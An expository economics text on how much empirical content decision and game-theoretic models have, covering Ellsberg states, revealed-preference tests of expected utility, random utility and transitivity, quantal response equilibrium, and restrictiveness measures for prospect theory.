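All these calculations take the states as given, but nobody observes how a person divides up the possibilities. This is true even of Ellsberg's urn, where the states seem obvious because the ball must be red, black or yellow. *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory* (Grabiszewski 2016) examines what happens if the analyst may choose the states freely. The outcomes keep their descriptions, whereas in the redescription of Allais's lotteries, regret turned one outcome into two.

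Grabiszewski defines a state as a list of what every act would pay. Ellsberg's four bets can each win or lose, so there are 16 states. Only three correspond to drawing a ball of some colour, but adding one of the other 13 is enough to explain the usual choices. The table gives one example of probabilities that do this.

| State | Probability | Bet I | Bet II | Bet III | Bet IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
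| Red ball | 32% | Wins | Loses | Wins | Loses |
| Black ball | 32% | Loses | Wins | Loses | Wins |
| Yellow ball | 32% | Loses | Loses | Wins | Wins |
| Extra state | 4% | Wins | Loses | Loses | Wins |
| Chance of winning | | 36% | 32% | 64% | 68% |

If the analyst adds a state in which only I and IV win, an expected-utility maximiser can prefer I to II and IV to III, however small the state's probability. A state in which only II and III win would explain the opposite choices. A model that allows such extra states fits all four patterns of choice, so it is empty for Ellsberg's experiment.

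The extra state makes no literal sense, because bet I wins only on red, and bet III would win on red too. Grabiszewski suggests it could represent a subject who misunderstands the bets or miscalculates the chances, and cites evidence that many students are poor at arithmetic. Such mistakes don't explain why the choices so often go in the same direction, since random ones should favour II and III just as often. Suspicion of the experimenter is a more specific explanation. Grabiszewski cites a 1992 argument by Joseph Kadane that, in Ellsberg's other experiment, with two urns, a tiny probability that the experimenter is malevolent is enough to reconcile the choices with expected utility.

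Grabiszewski's general theorem applies to any finite set of acts and outcomes, provided that each outcome is also available for sure. Some states and probabilities make the choices fit expected utility if two conditions hold:

- The person's preferences over the acts are complete and transitive.
- The person ranks every act with an uncertain result strictly below its best possible outcome and strictly above its worst.

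The second condition can fail for sensible reasons. In one of Grabiszewski's examples, Ann is sure to have a good holiday in Georgia but might have a good or bad one in Hawaii, where she has never been. She chooses Hawaii because she likes to learn about new places. No choice of states can reconcile this with expected utility over the quality of the holiday. So the model still has some content, but it requires little more than a fixed ranking of acts, and the sure-thing principle no longer rules anything out.

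In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) conclude from this theorem that the existence of an expected-utility representation has "little empirical content", and that this content comes from what the states and outcomes mean. An experiment therefore tests expected utility together with the analyst's view of the states. They warn that a test of rationality should not merely check whether the subject sees the problem as the experimenter does.

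Grabiszewski proposes to fix this with a larger experiment, in which extra bets reveal whether the person gives the strange states any probability. If a bet that pays only in a strange state is worth nothing to the person, that state cannot explain the other choices. But this works only if everyone agrees about when the new bet pays. The theorem also applies to the larger experiment, so an analyst who is still free to choose the states could add one in which the new bet fails to pay.

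Blume and colleagues start instead from the person's own description of the problem. They treat the options as instructions, such as "if the price is below $600, buy 100 shares, otherwise buy none", and construct the states from the conditions in them. An axiom called cancellation then largely replaces the sure-thing principle. In Ellsberg's experiment, exactly one of bets I and IV wins whatever the colour of the ball, and so does exactly one of II and III. The two pairs give the same prizes on every colour, so under cancellation a person who prefers I to II cannot also prefer IV to III. These choices can again refute the model, but only if we assume the person believes the ball has exactly one colour.

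### Portfolios with known probabilities

Experimenters can avoid much of this difficulty by describing the states and telling subjects their probabilities. The unknown is then the utility of money, which the VC dimension calculations held fixed. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, developed a test for this case and applied it to a 2007 experiment by Choi and colleagues at Berkeley. Each of the 93 students made 50 decisions about how to divide a budget between two securities. Each unit of the first security paid a token if the first state occurred, and each unit of the second paid a token if the second state occurred. The states were equally likely for 47 students and had probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 for the other 46.

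The decisions resemble purchases of tea and coffee at changing prices, so an observer can check them against the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Expected utility requires more. Suppose the states are equally likely, the securities cost 1 and 2, and someone spends 10 on 2 units of the cheaper security and 4 of the more expensive one. Buying 4 of the cheaper and 2 of the more expensive would have given the same chances of the same payoffs for 8, leaving 2 to buy more. This single choice satisfies GARP but violates stochastic dominance, the principle that a person should not pass up better chances of higher payoffs.

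Testing expected utility itself is harder because each budget contains infinitely many portfolios. Polisson and colleagues prove that an observer needs to consider only payoffs of zero and the amounts that the person chose at some point. Suppose someone chose the portfolios (2, 4), (6, 1) and (4, 3) from three budgets, where the numbers are the payoffs in each state. The relevant amounts are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If the first budget could also have bought (1, 6), the utilities must satisfy

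*p*₁*u*(2) + *p*₂*u*(4) ≥ *p*₁*u*(1) + *p*₂*u*(6),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the known probabilities. There is one such inequality for each affordable combination of these amounts, with strict inequality if the combination would have left money over. If some increasing utilities satisfy them all, then a continuous, increasing utility function fits the choices from the complete budgets.

Only two of the 93 students made choices that fitted expected utility exactly, and only 16 satisfied GARP. Polisson and colleagues therefore also allowed small mistakes. At an efficiency threshold of 0.9, each choice has to be at least as good as anything that 90% of the budget could have bought. At this threshold, 75 students satisfied GARP, 63 also respected stochastic dominance and 48 fitted expected utility. Choices drawn at random from the same kinds of budget would almost never satisfy even GARP.

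Polisson and colleagues generated random choices that already respected stochastic dominance, to see whether expected utility added anything to it. They also tested rank-dependent utility, a rival that applies the Choquet formula to utilities, using distorted versions of the known probabilities as weights. The table compares the random choices with those of the students who respected dominance at the same threshold.

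| Threshold and model | Students, equal probabilities | Random records | Students, unequal probabilities | Random records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, expected utility | 30 of 30 | 13% | 18 of 33 | 0% |
| 0.90, rank-dependent utility | 30 of 30 | 25% | 33 of 33 | 1% |
| 0.95, expected utility | 18 of 23 | 1% | 12 of 26 | 0% |
| 0.95, rank-dependent utility | 23 of 23 | 1% | 24 of 26 | 0% |

Far more students than random records satisfy expected utility, so its success is not a result of easy budgets. With equal probabilities and a threshold of 0.9, rank-dependent utility explains no additional students and fits random records more often. Selten's measure, the hit rate minus the share of random records that fit, is 0.87 for expected utility and 0.75 for rank-dependent utility. With unequal probabilities, the extra freedom of rank-dependent utility is justified because it explains 15 more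 students while still excluding almost all random records. Its score is then 0.99, compared with 0.55 for expected utility.

In these results, utility only has to increase with money. If it must also be concave, so that the person never likes risk, the number of students who fit expected utility at the 0.9 threshold falls from 48 to 34. Concavity excludes some choices when the utility function must be the same in both states, although it excluded none for a shopper with linear budgets.

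A later experiment used three equally likely states, which makes the test more demanding and separates rival models that coincide when there are only two. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at a threshold of 0.95, 63.1% of subjects were consistent with maximising some utility function, 28.0% also respected stochastic dominance, and 16.1% fitted expected utility. Most of those who failed expected utility had therefore violated a principle that its best-known rivals share. Regret theories, which allow circular preferences, would not have explained the violations of GARP either, because every subject who violated it also made at least one pair of directly contradictory choices.

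## Random choice and noisy play in games

A person's preferences may change from one choice to the next, so directly contradictory choices need not be mistakes. If an observer offers the same menu many times and records how often the person takes each option, each conceivable behaviour is a list of frequencies. There are infinitely many such lists, so a model's permissiveness is again measured by volume, as it was for shopping baskets. It is the share of the volume of all possible lists that the model allows.

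### Rankings drawn at random

In a random utility model, a person draws a ranking without ties from a fixed probability distribution each time they choose, and takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is the total probability of the rankings that put *x* above *y*. The distribution must be the same for every menu, because a model that let it change with the menu would be as empty as one that lets the ranking vary freely.

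Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of Jim, a student who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each in 20 cases out of 30. Her majority choices form a cycle because she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place.

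| Day | Places from nearest to furthest |
|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre, library, coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library, coffee shop, alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop, alumni centre, library |

Another student, Bob, has an advisor who picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 30% of the time. No mixture of rankings can produce these choices. Any ranking that puts the coffee shop above the alumni centre must also put the library above the alumni centre or the coffee shop above the library. The advisor makes each of those two choices only 10% of the time, so a mixture of rankings could put the coffee shop above the alumni centre at most 20% of the time.

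The general condition comes from counting. Take the three statements "*x* is above *y*", "*y* is above *z*" and "*z* is above *x*". In any ranking, either one or two of them are true, because three would make a circle and none would make the reverse circle. The average number of true statements therefore lies between 1 and 2 for any mixture of rankings:

1 ≤ P(*x* over *y*) + P(*y* over *z*) + P(*z* over *x*) ≤ 2.

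The sum is exactly 2 for Jim's advisor and 2.1 for Bob's. For three options, the condition is also sufficient, so any three probabilities that satisfy it fit some distribution over the six rankings.

The three probabilities define a point in a cube with sides of length 1. The points whose sum is below 1 form a pyramid in one corner, with a base of area 1/2 and a height of 1, so its volume is 1/6. The points whose sum is above 2 form an identical pyramid in the opposite corner. Random utility therefore allows 1 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 2/3 of the cube. If the person could also draw the two circular patterns, the model would allow the whole cube and be empty.

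An older test, weak stochastic transitivity, requires only that the majority choices not form a circle. The test allows 3/4 of the cube, but this region doesn't contain all of the random utility region. Jim's advisor fails the older test even though she follows a ranking every time she chooses.

| Random utility | Majority choices without a circle | Share of the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Fits | Fits | 15/24 |
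| Fits | Fails | 1/24 |
| Fails | Fits | 3/24 |
| Fails | Fails | 5/24 |

### Repeated choices between gambles

Five options form ten pairs, each with its own choice probability. The majority choices across these pairs can form 1,024 patterns, of which 120 fit a ranking, so weak stochastic transitivity allows about 11.7% of the conceivable combinations of probabilities. Regenwetter and colleagues report that random utility allows a smaller share.

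The condition on trios is still sufficient with five options, where it gives 20 inequalities, but not with six. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion paper by the same three researchers, reports that a complete list has 910 inequalities for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight.

Regenwetter and colleagues used the 20 inequalities to reanalyse a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky, which many later papers cite as evidence of circular preferences. Tversky had selected eight students from 18 because they seemed prone to circular choices. Each chose 20 times from each pair of five gambles. Six of the eight had choice proportions outside the random utility region, but a finite sample can fall outside by chance. Only one student's proportions were far enough outside for the difference to be statistically significant.

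They then ran a similar experiment with three sets of gambles and 18 students they had not screened, which gave 54 data sets. They report 36 of these as inside the region in their table of results, but 23 in their text. Only two data sets violated the model significantly, and both came from the same student. The test could detect violations, since it rejected the model 76.6% of the time when the researchers simulated choices from 1,000 sets of probabilities outside the region.

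Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts this approach with one in which a person keeps the same true preferences throughout a block of trials and varies only through random error. The difference matters because frequencies don't record which choices occurred together. Suppose someone's choices from three pairs form a circle in half of the blocks and the reverse circle in the other half. Every frequency is then 1/2 and the sum is 1.5, so random utility fits the frequencies perfectly, but looking at each block separately would show that none fits a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of circular preferences might also explain their data, but they prefer the more restrictive model.

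### Adding larger menus

Random utility rules out much more when the observer also sees choices from larger menus. Let *A* be the full set of options and *p*ₓ(*M*) the probability of choosing *x* from menu *M*. For every option *x* and every set *B* of other options, the Block–Marschak condition is

Σ (−1)^(|*B*| − |*C*|) *p*ₓ(*A* − *C*) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over every subset *C* of *B*, including the empty set and *B* itself, |*B*| is the number of options in *B*, and *A* − *C* is the full set without *C*. The left side is the probability that every option in *B* ranks above *x* and every other option ranks below it, which cannot be negative. In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that these conditions are also sufficient if the observer sees every menu.

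With the three drinks, the conditions for tea say the following:

| Options that rank above tea | Condition |
|---|---|
| None | P(tea from all three) ≥ 0 |
| Coffee | P(tea from tea and juice) ≥ P(tea from all three) |
| Juice | P(tea from tea and coffee) ≥ P(tea from all three) |
| Coffee and juice | 1 + P(tea from all three) ≥ P(tea from tea and coffee) + P(tea from tea and juice) |

The middle two rows exclude the attraction effect. With three options, the last row follows from the corresponding conditions for coffee and juice, so it is enough to check that no drink is chosen more often when another is added to the menu.

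Suppose a person chooses tea, coffee and juice from the full set with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. Under the model, the probability of choosing tea over coffee must be at least *a* and at most 1 − *b*, a range of length *c*. The ranges for the other two pairs have lengths *b* and *a*. The model therefore allows a share *abc* of the possible pair probabilities, which averages 1/60 over all possible values of *a*, *b* and *c*. It allows 2/3 of conceivable behaviour when the observer sees only choices from pairs, but only 1/60 when the observer also sees choices from the full set.

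For records with missing menus, Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition similar to the one for pairs. For any list of possible choices from the observed menus, with repeats allowed, the probabilities must not add up to more than the largest number of those choices that a single ranking could produce. For a circle of three pairs, that number is 2. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Gonczarowski, Kominers and Shorrer, 2020) extends this result to infinite data sets.

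An observer who sees choices from only one menu can't refute random utility. If a person takes tea 50% of the time, coffee 30% and juice 20%, the modeller can assign 50% probability to a ranking with tea first, 30% to one with coffee first and 20% to one with juice first. Economists who study games often have data from only one menu.

### Players who make errors

In a normal-form game, each player chooses an action without seeing the others' choices, and the combination of actions determines everyone's payoffs. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's behaviour is a best response to everyone else's. In the following variant of matching pennies, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

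| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Down** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The only Nash equilibrium has the row player choosing Up half the time and the column player choosing Left one time in six. Experimental subjects often depart from Nash equilibrium in games like this. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium (QRE) to explain such departures. Each player adds a random error to the expected payoff of every action and takes the action with the highest total. Let *u*ⱼ(*p*) be a player's expected payoff from action *j* when the others choose with probabilities *p*, and let *ε*ⱼ be the error. Behaviour is a QRE if, for every player and action,

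*p*ⱼ = probability that *u*ⱼ(*p*) + *ε*ⱼ ≥ *u*ₖ(*p*) + *ε*ₖ for every action *k*.

The errors may represent miscalculations or parts of a player's payoff that the modeller has left out. Each player responds to how the others actually behave, including their errors.

In most applications, economists assume that the errors for different actions are independent draws from one particular distribution, which gives the logit formula

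*p*ⱼ = e^(*λu*ⱼ) / Σₖ e^(*λu*ₖ).

When *λ* is 0, the player chooses at random. As *λ* grows, errors matter less and behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. The economist estimates *λ* from the data.

### Errors that fit any behaviour

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that QRE is empty for any single normal-form game unless the modeller restricts the errors further. Take any finite game and any choice probabilities that give every action a positive chance. The modeller can choose error distributions that make those probabilities a QRE, even under either of these restrictions:

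- The errors have mean zero and are independent across a player's actions, but may have different distributions.
- The errors have mean zero and the same distribution for each of a player's actions, but may depend on one another.

Suppose one action pays 0 and another pays 1, and a player chooses the worse action 90% of the time. A model in which the player picks the action with the higher total of payoff plus error can fit this behaviour if the worse action's error is 2 higher than the better action's with probability 0.9 and 18 lower with probability 0.1. The average difference between the errors is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 18 = 0, but the worse action's total is higher by 1 in 90% of cases and lower by 19 in the rest.

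In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) show two ways to produce such a difference. In the first, the errors are independent but have different distributions: the better action has no error, and the worse action's error is either 2 or −18. In the second, the better action's error is a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 20. The worse action's error is that number plus 2, with 20 subtracted if the sum exceeds 20. Both errors are then uniformly distributed between 0 and 20, and subtracting 10 from each makes their means zero. The worse action's error is 2 higher than the better action's when the number drawn is below 18, which happens 90% of the time, and 18 lower otherwise.

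The definition of QRE requires errors to have a smooth distribution, so an error that is always exactly 2 or −18 does not qualify. Haile and colleagues note that errors drawn from narrow bell curves around such values can also match the choice probabilities exactly.

The proof shows that a game is no more restrictive than a single person's choice, even though each player's behaviour affects the others' payoffs. Once the modeller knows how everyone behaved, they can calculate the expected payoff of every action and fit each player separately. Suppose that in the game above the row player chooses Up only 10% of the time, while the column player chooses Left 90% of the time. The expected payoff is then 8 from Up and −0.8 from Down. An error difference that favours Down by 10 with probability 0.9 and Up by 90 with probability 0.1 explains why the row player usually chooses Down despite losing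 8.8 on average. The column player's expected payoff is 1.6 higher from Left than from Right, so a smaller error explains the few choices of Right.

If the errors are independent and identically distributed, a player cannot choose the worse of two actions 90% of the time. Whenever a pair of errors leads the player to choose the worse action, swapping the two errors would lead the player to choose the better one, and the swapped pair is equally likely. The player therefore chooses the worse action at most half the time. The same argument works for any two actions among several, so a player never chooses an action more often than one with a higher expected payoff.

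The theorem also limits what an observer could learn about unknown payoffs. If known payoffs don't restrict behaviour in a game, then that behaviour can't reveal anything about the payoffs.

### What the good fits had shown

By the time Haile and colleagues published their proof, QRE had fitted data from auctions, bargaining, coordination games and other experiments, often much better than Nash equilibrium had. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong wrote in 2004 that it "should replace Nash as the static benchmark". These results still have value after the proof, because almost all of them assumed independent, identically distributed errors, usually with the logit formula. But within a single game, those assumptions supplied all the empirical content. A good fit therefore supports QRE and the assumed errors jointly, and repeating the same game more often would not show which of the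 two explains the fit.

How much a logit fit shows also depends on the game. When each player has several actions, the logit formula often allows only a curve through the space of possible behaviour, so a close fit is impressive. But in one game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, each player had three actions, and one of them was unattractive to anyone who expected errors. Above a certain value of *λ*, the logit formula gives that action a probability near zero but allows almost any division between the other two, as long as the one with the higher payoff is at least as common. If players avoid the unattractive action, as many theories would predict, the logit formula adds almost nothing to the requirement that better actions be more common. Haile and colleagues recommend that economists calculate and publish the range of behaviour the model allows in each game they study.

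A failed test of quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is ambiguous in the same way. In 2003, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected QRE with independent, identically distributed errors in a matching-pennies experiment, but could fit the data after adding risk aversion. A failure counts against QRE itself only if one trusts the assumptions about errors and payoffs.

### Requiring better actions to be more common

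Goeree and colleagues responded to an early version of the theorem by proposing regular QRE. Instead of describing the errors, they describe how a player's choice probabilities depend on expected payoffs, and impose four axioms:

- **Interiority.** Every action has a positive probability.
- **Continuity.** Probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- **Responsiveness.** If the expected payoff of one action rises and the others stay the same, the player chooses that action more often.
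- **Monotonicity.** An action with a higher expected payoff is more common than one with a lower expected payoff.

An observer can check monotonicity in a single game. In the matching-pennies game, let *q* be the probability of Up and *p* the probability of Left. Up pays more than Down if *p* is above 1/6, and Left pays more than Right if *q* is below 1/2. If *q* were below 1/2, the column player would choose Left more than half the time. Up would then be the better action, so *q* would have to be above 1/2, which is a contradiction. So *q* must be at least 1/2, and *p* must then lie between 1/6 and 1/2. Monotonicity therefore allows 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of the conceivable behaviour.

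| Version of the model | Share of behaviour allowed in this game |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 (a single point) |
| Logit errors, same *λ* for both players | 0 (a curve) |
| Logit errors, a separate *λ* for each player | 1/6 |
| Regular QRE | 1/6 |
| Mean-zero errors that are independent or identically distributed, but not necessarily both | 1 |

If *λ* can differ between the players, the logit formula therefore rules out nothing that regular QRE allows in this game. Haile and colleagues report that McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber let *λ* differ in 2000, after logit QRE with a common *λ* failed to fit their data from similar games.

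Monotonicity is a substantive assumption, because plausible errors can violate it. Suppose three options pay 1, 2 and 3, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances of 10, 0.01 and 0.01. The worst option is then chosen about 26% of the time and the middle one almost never. Goeree and colleagues, who devised the example, say the worst option would be chosen about half the time, but its error would need a much larger variance for that to happen. They know of no systematic evidence that people behave like this. Still, a modeller who has reason to think some payoffs are harder to judge than others might not want to rule out such behaviour.

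Goeree, Holt and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, drop the other axioms and require only that each player's choice probabilities have the same order as their expected payoffs. The model predicts a set of possible behaviours instead of a single point, so it doesn't need a formula for the errors. According to the abstract, this set contains the predictions of all QRE models. Given the theorem of Haile and colleagues, "all" can only mean all QRE models that satisfy monotonicity.

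The share of possible behaviour that the model allows falls to zero at a factorial rate as the number of actions grows. For example, a player may have *K* actions whose expected payoffs are all different and don't depend on what the others do. The player's choice probabilities can have *K*! orders, and the model allows only the one that matches the payoffs. It therefore allows 1/6 of this player's possible behaviour with three actions and 1/120 with five.

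### Holding the errors fixed across games

Haile and colleagues prefer tests that compare behaviour in different games. These comparisons can test the model if the error distribution has to stay the same, but not if the modeller can choose new errors for every game. Suppose a player takes the worse of two actions 60% of the time when it pays 1 less than the other. When it pays 1.5 less, the same errors can't raise this to 80%, because any errors large enough to overcome a disadvantage of 1.5 would also overcome 1. For a single person facing these two choices, the probability of taking the worse action can't rise as its disadvantage grows, so half of all conceivable pairs of probabilities fit the model.

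With more actions, the test ranks them by how much the player's expected payoff from each rose between the games, after subtracting each game's average across the actions. The combined probability of the top-ranked actions must not fall, however many of them one includes. For example, three actions might each pay 3 in the first game, and 6, 4 and 2 in the second. After subtracting the averages of 3 and 4, the changes are +2, 0 and −2. The probability of the first action must not fall and that of the third must not rise, but that of the second can move either way.

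Regular QRE makes a similar prediction for matching pennies. If the row player's prize of 9 for Up and Left increases, and each player's response to expected payoffs stays the same, the row player chooses Up more often and the column player chooses Left less often. Nash equilibrium predicts no change in how often the row player chooses Up. Goeree and colleagues cite several experiments in which players responded to their own payoffs in the way QRE predicts.

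Evidence is mixed on whether one error distribution can explain several games. Most early papers estimated a new *λ* for each version of a game. Capra and colleagues needed only one distribution for a 1999 experiment on the traveler's dilemma, but Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected a fixed distribution in a 2002 auction experiment, and Camerer, Ho and Chong found that it predicted poorly across the games they studied. The size of the stakes may be one reason. Goeree and colleagues point out that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but would be common in one about hundreds of dollars.

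Haile and colleagues therefore suggest another test, which removes actions without changing the payoffs. Each remaining action must keep the same expected payoff, so the other players must not change how they respond to it. One suitable game has two players who move in turn, with some of the first player's actions removed. The second player sees the first player's action and has no reason to respond to it differently because another action is unavailable. If the distribution of errors on the remaining actions also stays the same, the first player's choices fit QRE if and only if they satisfy the Block–Marschak conditions. With three actions, observing the full game and all three versions with one action removed gives the same kind of data as observing choices from three drinks and from every pair of them. QRE allows any interior behaviour in each of these four games alone, but only 1/60 of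 the possible behaviour across all four.

### When monotone errors exclude too much

One can also restore empirical content by keeping QRE's additive errors and allowing only error distributions that always satisfy monotonicity. In games where no player has more than two actions, this allows the same behaviour as regular QRE. Goeree and colleagues left open whether this holds in larger games. Velez and Brown (2019), in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE*, prove that it does not. Once one player has three actions, such a model can exclude behaviour that satisfies monotonicity.

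Their proof uses a game like the one below. The payoffs shown are only the first player's, from actions *a*, *b* and *c*. The second player earns 1 from Safe and 0 from Risky.

| Second player's action | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Risky | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the second player chooses Safe 99% of the time. The first player's expected payoffs from *a*, *b* and *c* are then 4.96, 4.97 and 4.99. If the first player chooses *a* 3% of the time, *b* 35% and *c* 62%, the actions with higher expected payoffs have higher probabilities. But no QRE with errors that always satisfy monotonicity can produce these probabilities, because such a QRE can't give *b* a probability above 1/3.

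The reason is clearest when the errors are interchangeable, meaning that any three values are equally likely to fall on the three actions in each possible order. Let the values be 0, *x* and *y*, from smallest to largest.

| Errors on *a*, *b* and *c* | Can *b* have the highest total? |
|---|---|
| 0, *x*, *y* | No, because *c* has a higher payoff and a larger error |
| *x*, 0, *y* | No, for the same reason |
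| *y*, 0, *x* | No, for the same reason |
| *x*, *y*, 0 | Possibly |
| 0, *y*, *x* | Only if *y* − *x* is more than *c*'s payoff advantage over *b* |
| *y*, *x*, 0 | Only if *y* − *x* is less than *b*'s payoff advantage over *a* |

The payoff from *c* is 0.02 higher than from *b*, but the payoff from *b* is only 0.01 higher than from *a*, so *y* − *x* cannot satisfy both of the last two conditions. At most two of the six equally likely orders favour *b*, which limits its probability to 1/3. Velez and Brown show that this limit holds for all additive errors that always satisfy monotonicity, even if they are not interchangeable.

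If all the first player's possible choice probabilities count equally, monotonicity allows 1/6 of them, and a third of those give *b* more than 1/3. Additive errors rule out that third, which reduces the share to at most 1/9, although nobody intended to impose this restriction. Velez and Brown argue that real players might well violate it. When the second player is careful, the first player has little to lose from any action, and may choose carelessly while still favouring the better ones. They note that in some experiments with second-price auctions, which have a similar structure, people chose the dominant strategy less than 30% of the time. Regular QRE can come arbitrarily close to the behaviour that additive errors exclude, because it restricts choice probabilities without requiring them to come from errors added to payoffs.

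## Prospect theory, language models and approximate fit

In the matching-pennies game, the logit formula with one *λ* for both players allows only a curve of behaviours, which has no area. Many models that economists fit to data are also formulas with a few parameters, so by an exact count they rule out almost all behaviour, even if some setting of the parameters comes close to any given behaviour.

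### Why counting exact fits fails

Suppose an experimenter describes two lotteries, each of which pays $1 or nothing, and asks people what sure amount they would find exactly as good as each lottery. Economists call this amount the lottery's certainty equivalent. A conceivable behaviour is a pair of amounts between $0 and $1, which is a point in a square. Consider two models with a single parameter *t*, which can be any number from 0 to 1:

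- In the equal-value model, both lotteries are worth *t*.
- In the wave model, one lottery is worth *t* and the other is worth (1 + sin 1000*t*)/2, with the angle in radians.

Each model allows only a line or a curve, so both have an area of zero, and by Selten's measure (the hit rate minus the area) they are equally demanding. But the wave rises and falls about 159 times as *t* goes from 0 to 1 and passes within a cent of every point in the square, so an observer who can measure the amounts only to within a cent could never refute it. The hit rate doesn't distinguish the models, because real answers almost never lie exactly on the line or the curve.

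Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, notes that a volume-based measure gives every such formula the highest possible restrictiveness, however much behaviour it can approximate. With 25 lotteries and three parameters, for instance, the set of behaviour consistent with the formula is a three-dimensional surface in a 25-dimensional space, so its volume is zero.

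### Restrictiveness and completeness

In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg and colleagues replace the count of exact fits with a distance. They invent many behaviours at random, find the closest that the model can come to each, and compare the remaining error with that of a baseline, a simple rule that any sensible model should beat. A later statement of the measure is

restrictiveness = average of *d*(model, *f*) / average of *d*(baseline, *f*).

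Here *f* is an invented behaviour, and *d*(model, *f*) is the discrepancy, often the mean squared difference, between *f* and the nearest behaviour in the model's consistent set. A restrictiveness of 0 means the model can match essentially all the invented behaviours, and 1 means it comes no closer to them than the baseline does.

Completeness measures how well the model predicts real data:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error).

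The lowest possible error is usually above zero, because people give different answers to the same question. Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that researchers can estimate this error from a table of the best prediction for each question if they have enough answers to each. Otherwise, they can use a flexible machine-learning algorithm in place of the table.

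In the example with two lotteries, suppose the baseline predicts $0.50 for both and all pairs of amounts are equally likely. The baseline's squared error, added over the two lotteries, then averages 1/6. The equal-value model comes closest to invented amounts *a* and *b* by predicting their average for both lotteries, which leaves a squared error of (*a* − *b*)²/2. This averages 1/12, so the model's restrictiveness is 1/12 ÷ 1/6 = 0.5.

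Suppose real people value the lotteries at $0.60 and $0.80 on average, and differences between people add 0.05 to the error of any prediction. The baseline's error is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.15. The equal-value model does best with $0.70 for both, which gives an error of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.07. Its completeness is (0.15 − 0.07)/(0.15 − 0.05) = 0.8.

| Model | Area | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
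|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 for both lotteries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal values | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Wave | 0 | Below 0.001 | Above 0.999 |
| Any pair of amounts | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The wave model would have fitted any other answers almost as well, so its near-perfect completeness is not evidence about people. The equal-value model removes 80% of the avoidable error on the real data but only 50% on the invented data, so some of its success comes from how people behave.

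The 2020 version of the paper calculates the ratio for each invented behaviour and then averages the ratios. Both methods give 0.5 for the equal-value model, but their results can differ in other cases.

### Prospect theory on 25 lotteries

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, loosens expected utility by letting people give probabilities more or less weight than they deserve. In the version that economists usually fit, a lottery that pays *H* with probability *p* and a smaller prize *L* otherwise has the value

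*w*(*p*)*u*(*H*) + (1 − *w*(*p*))*u*(*L*),

where *u*(*z*) = *z*^*α* and *w*(*p*) = *δp*^*γ* / (*δp*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*).

A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sure amount with the same utility as the lottery. The parameter *α* sets the curvature of the utility of money. When *γ* is below 1, small probabilities tend to get too much weight and large ones too little. The parameter *δ* raises or lowers the weight on the larger prize. If all three parameters are 1, a lottery is worth its average payoff. Expected utility fixes *γ* and *δ* at 1 and lets only *α* vary.

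With *α* = 1, *γ* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.7, a 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs is worth 15.06 francs, compared with an average payoff of 19, and a 5% chance is worth 2.77 francs, compared with an average payoff of 1. Einsiedler reports that subjects in a Zurich experiment by Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper valued the 95% chance at 15.16 francs on average.

Fudenberg and colleagues used 25 lotteries with positive prizes from this research, with the average payoff as the baseline. They then invented 100 sets of certainty equivalents. Each amount had to lie between the lottery's two prizes, and improving a prize or the chance of the larger one could never lower a lottery's value. Within those limits, all sets were equally likely. The 2020 version gives these results:

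| Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| *α*, *γ* and *δ* | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| *γ* and *δ* | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| *α* and *γ* | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| *α* only (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The three-parameter version removes 95% of the avoidable error on the real data, but it also removes 71% on average on invented answers, so its good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Letting the utility of money curve, by freeing *α*, raises completeness only from 0.91 to 0.95 and lowers restrictiveness from 0.49 to 0.29. Prospect theory is harder to fit to invented answers about lotteries with three possible prizes, where its restrictiveness is 0.50.

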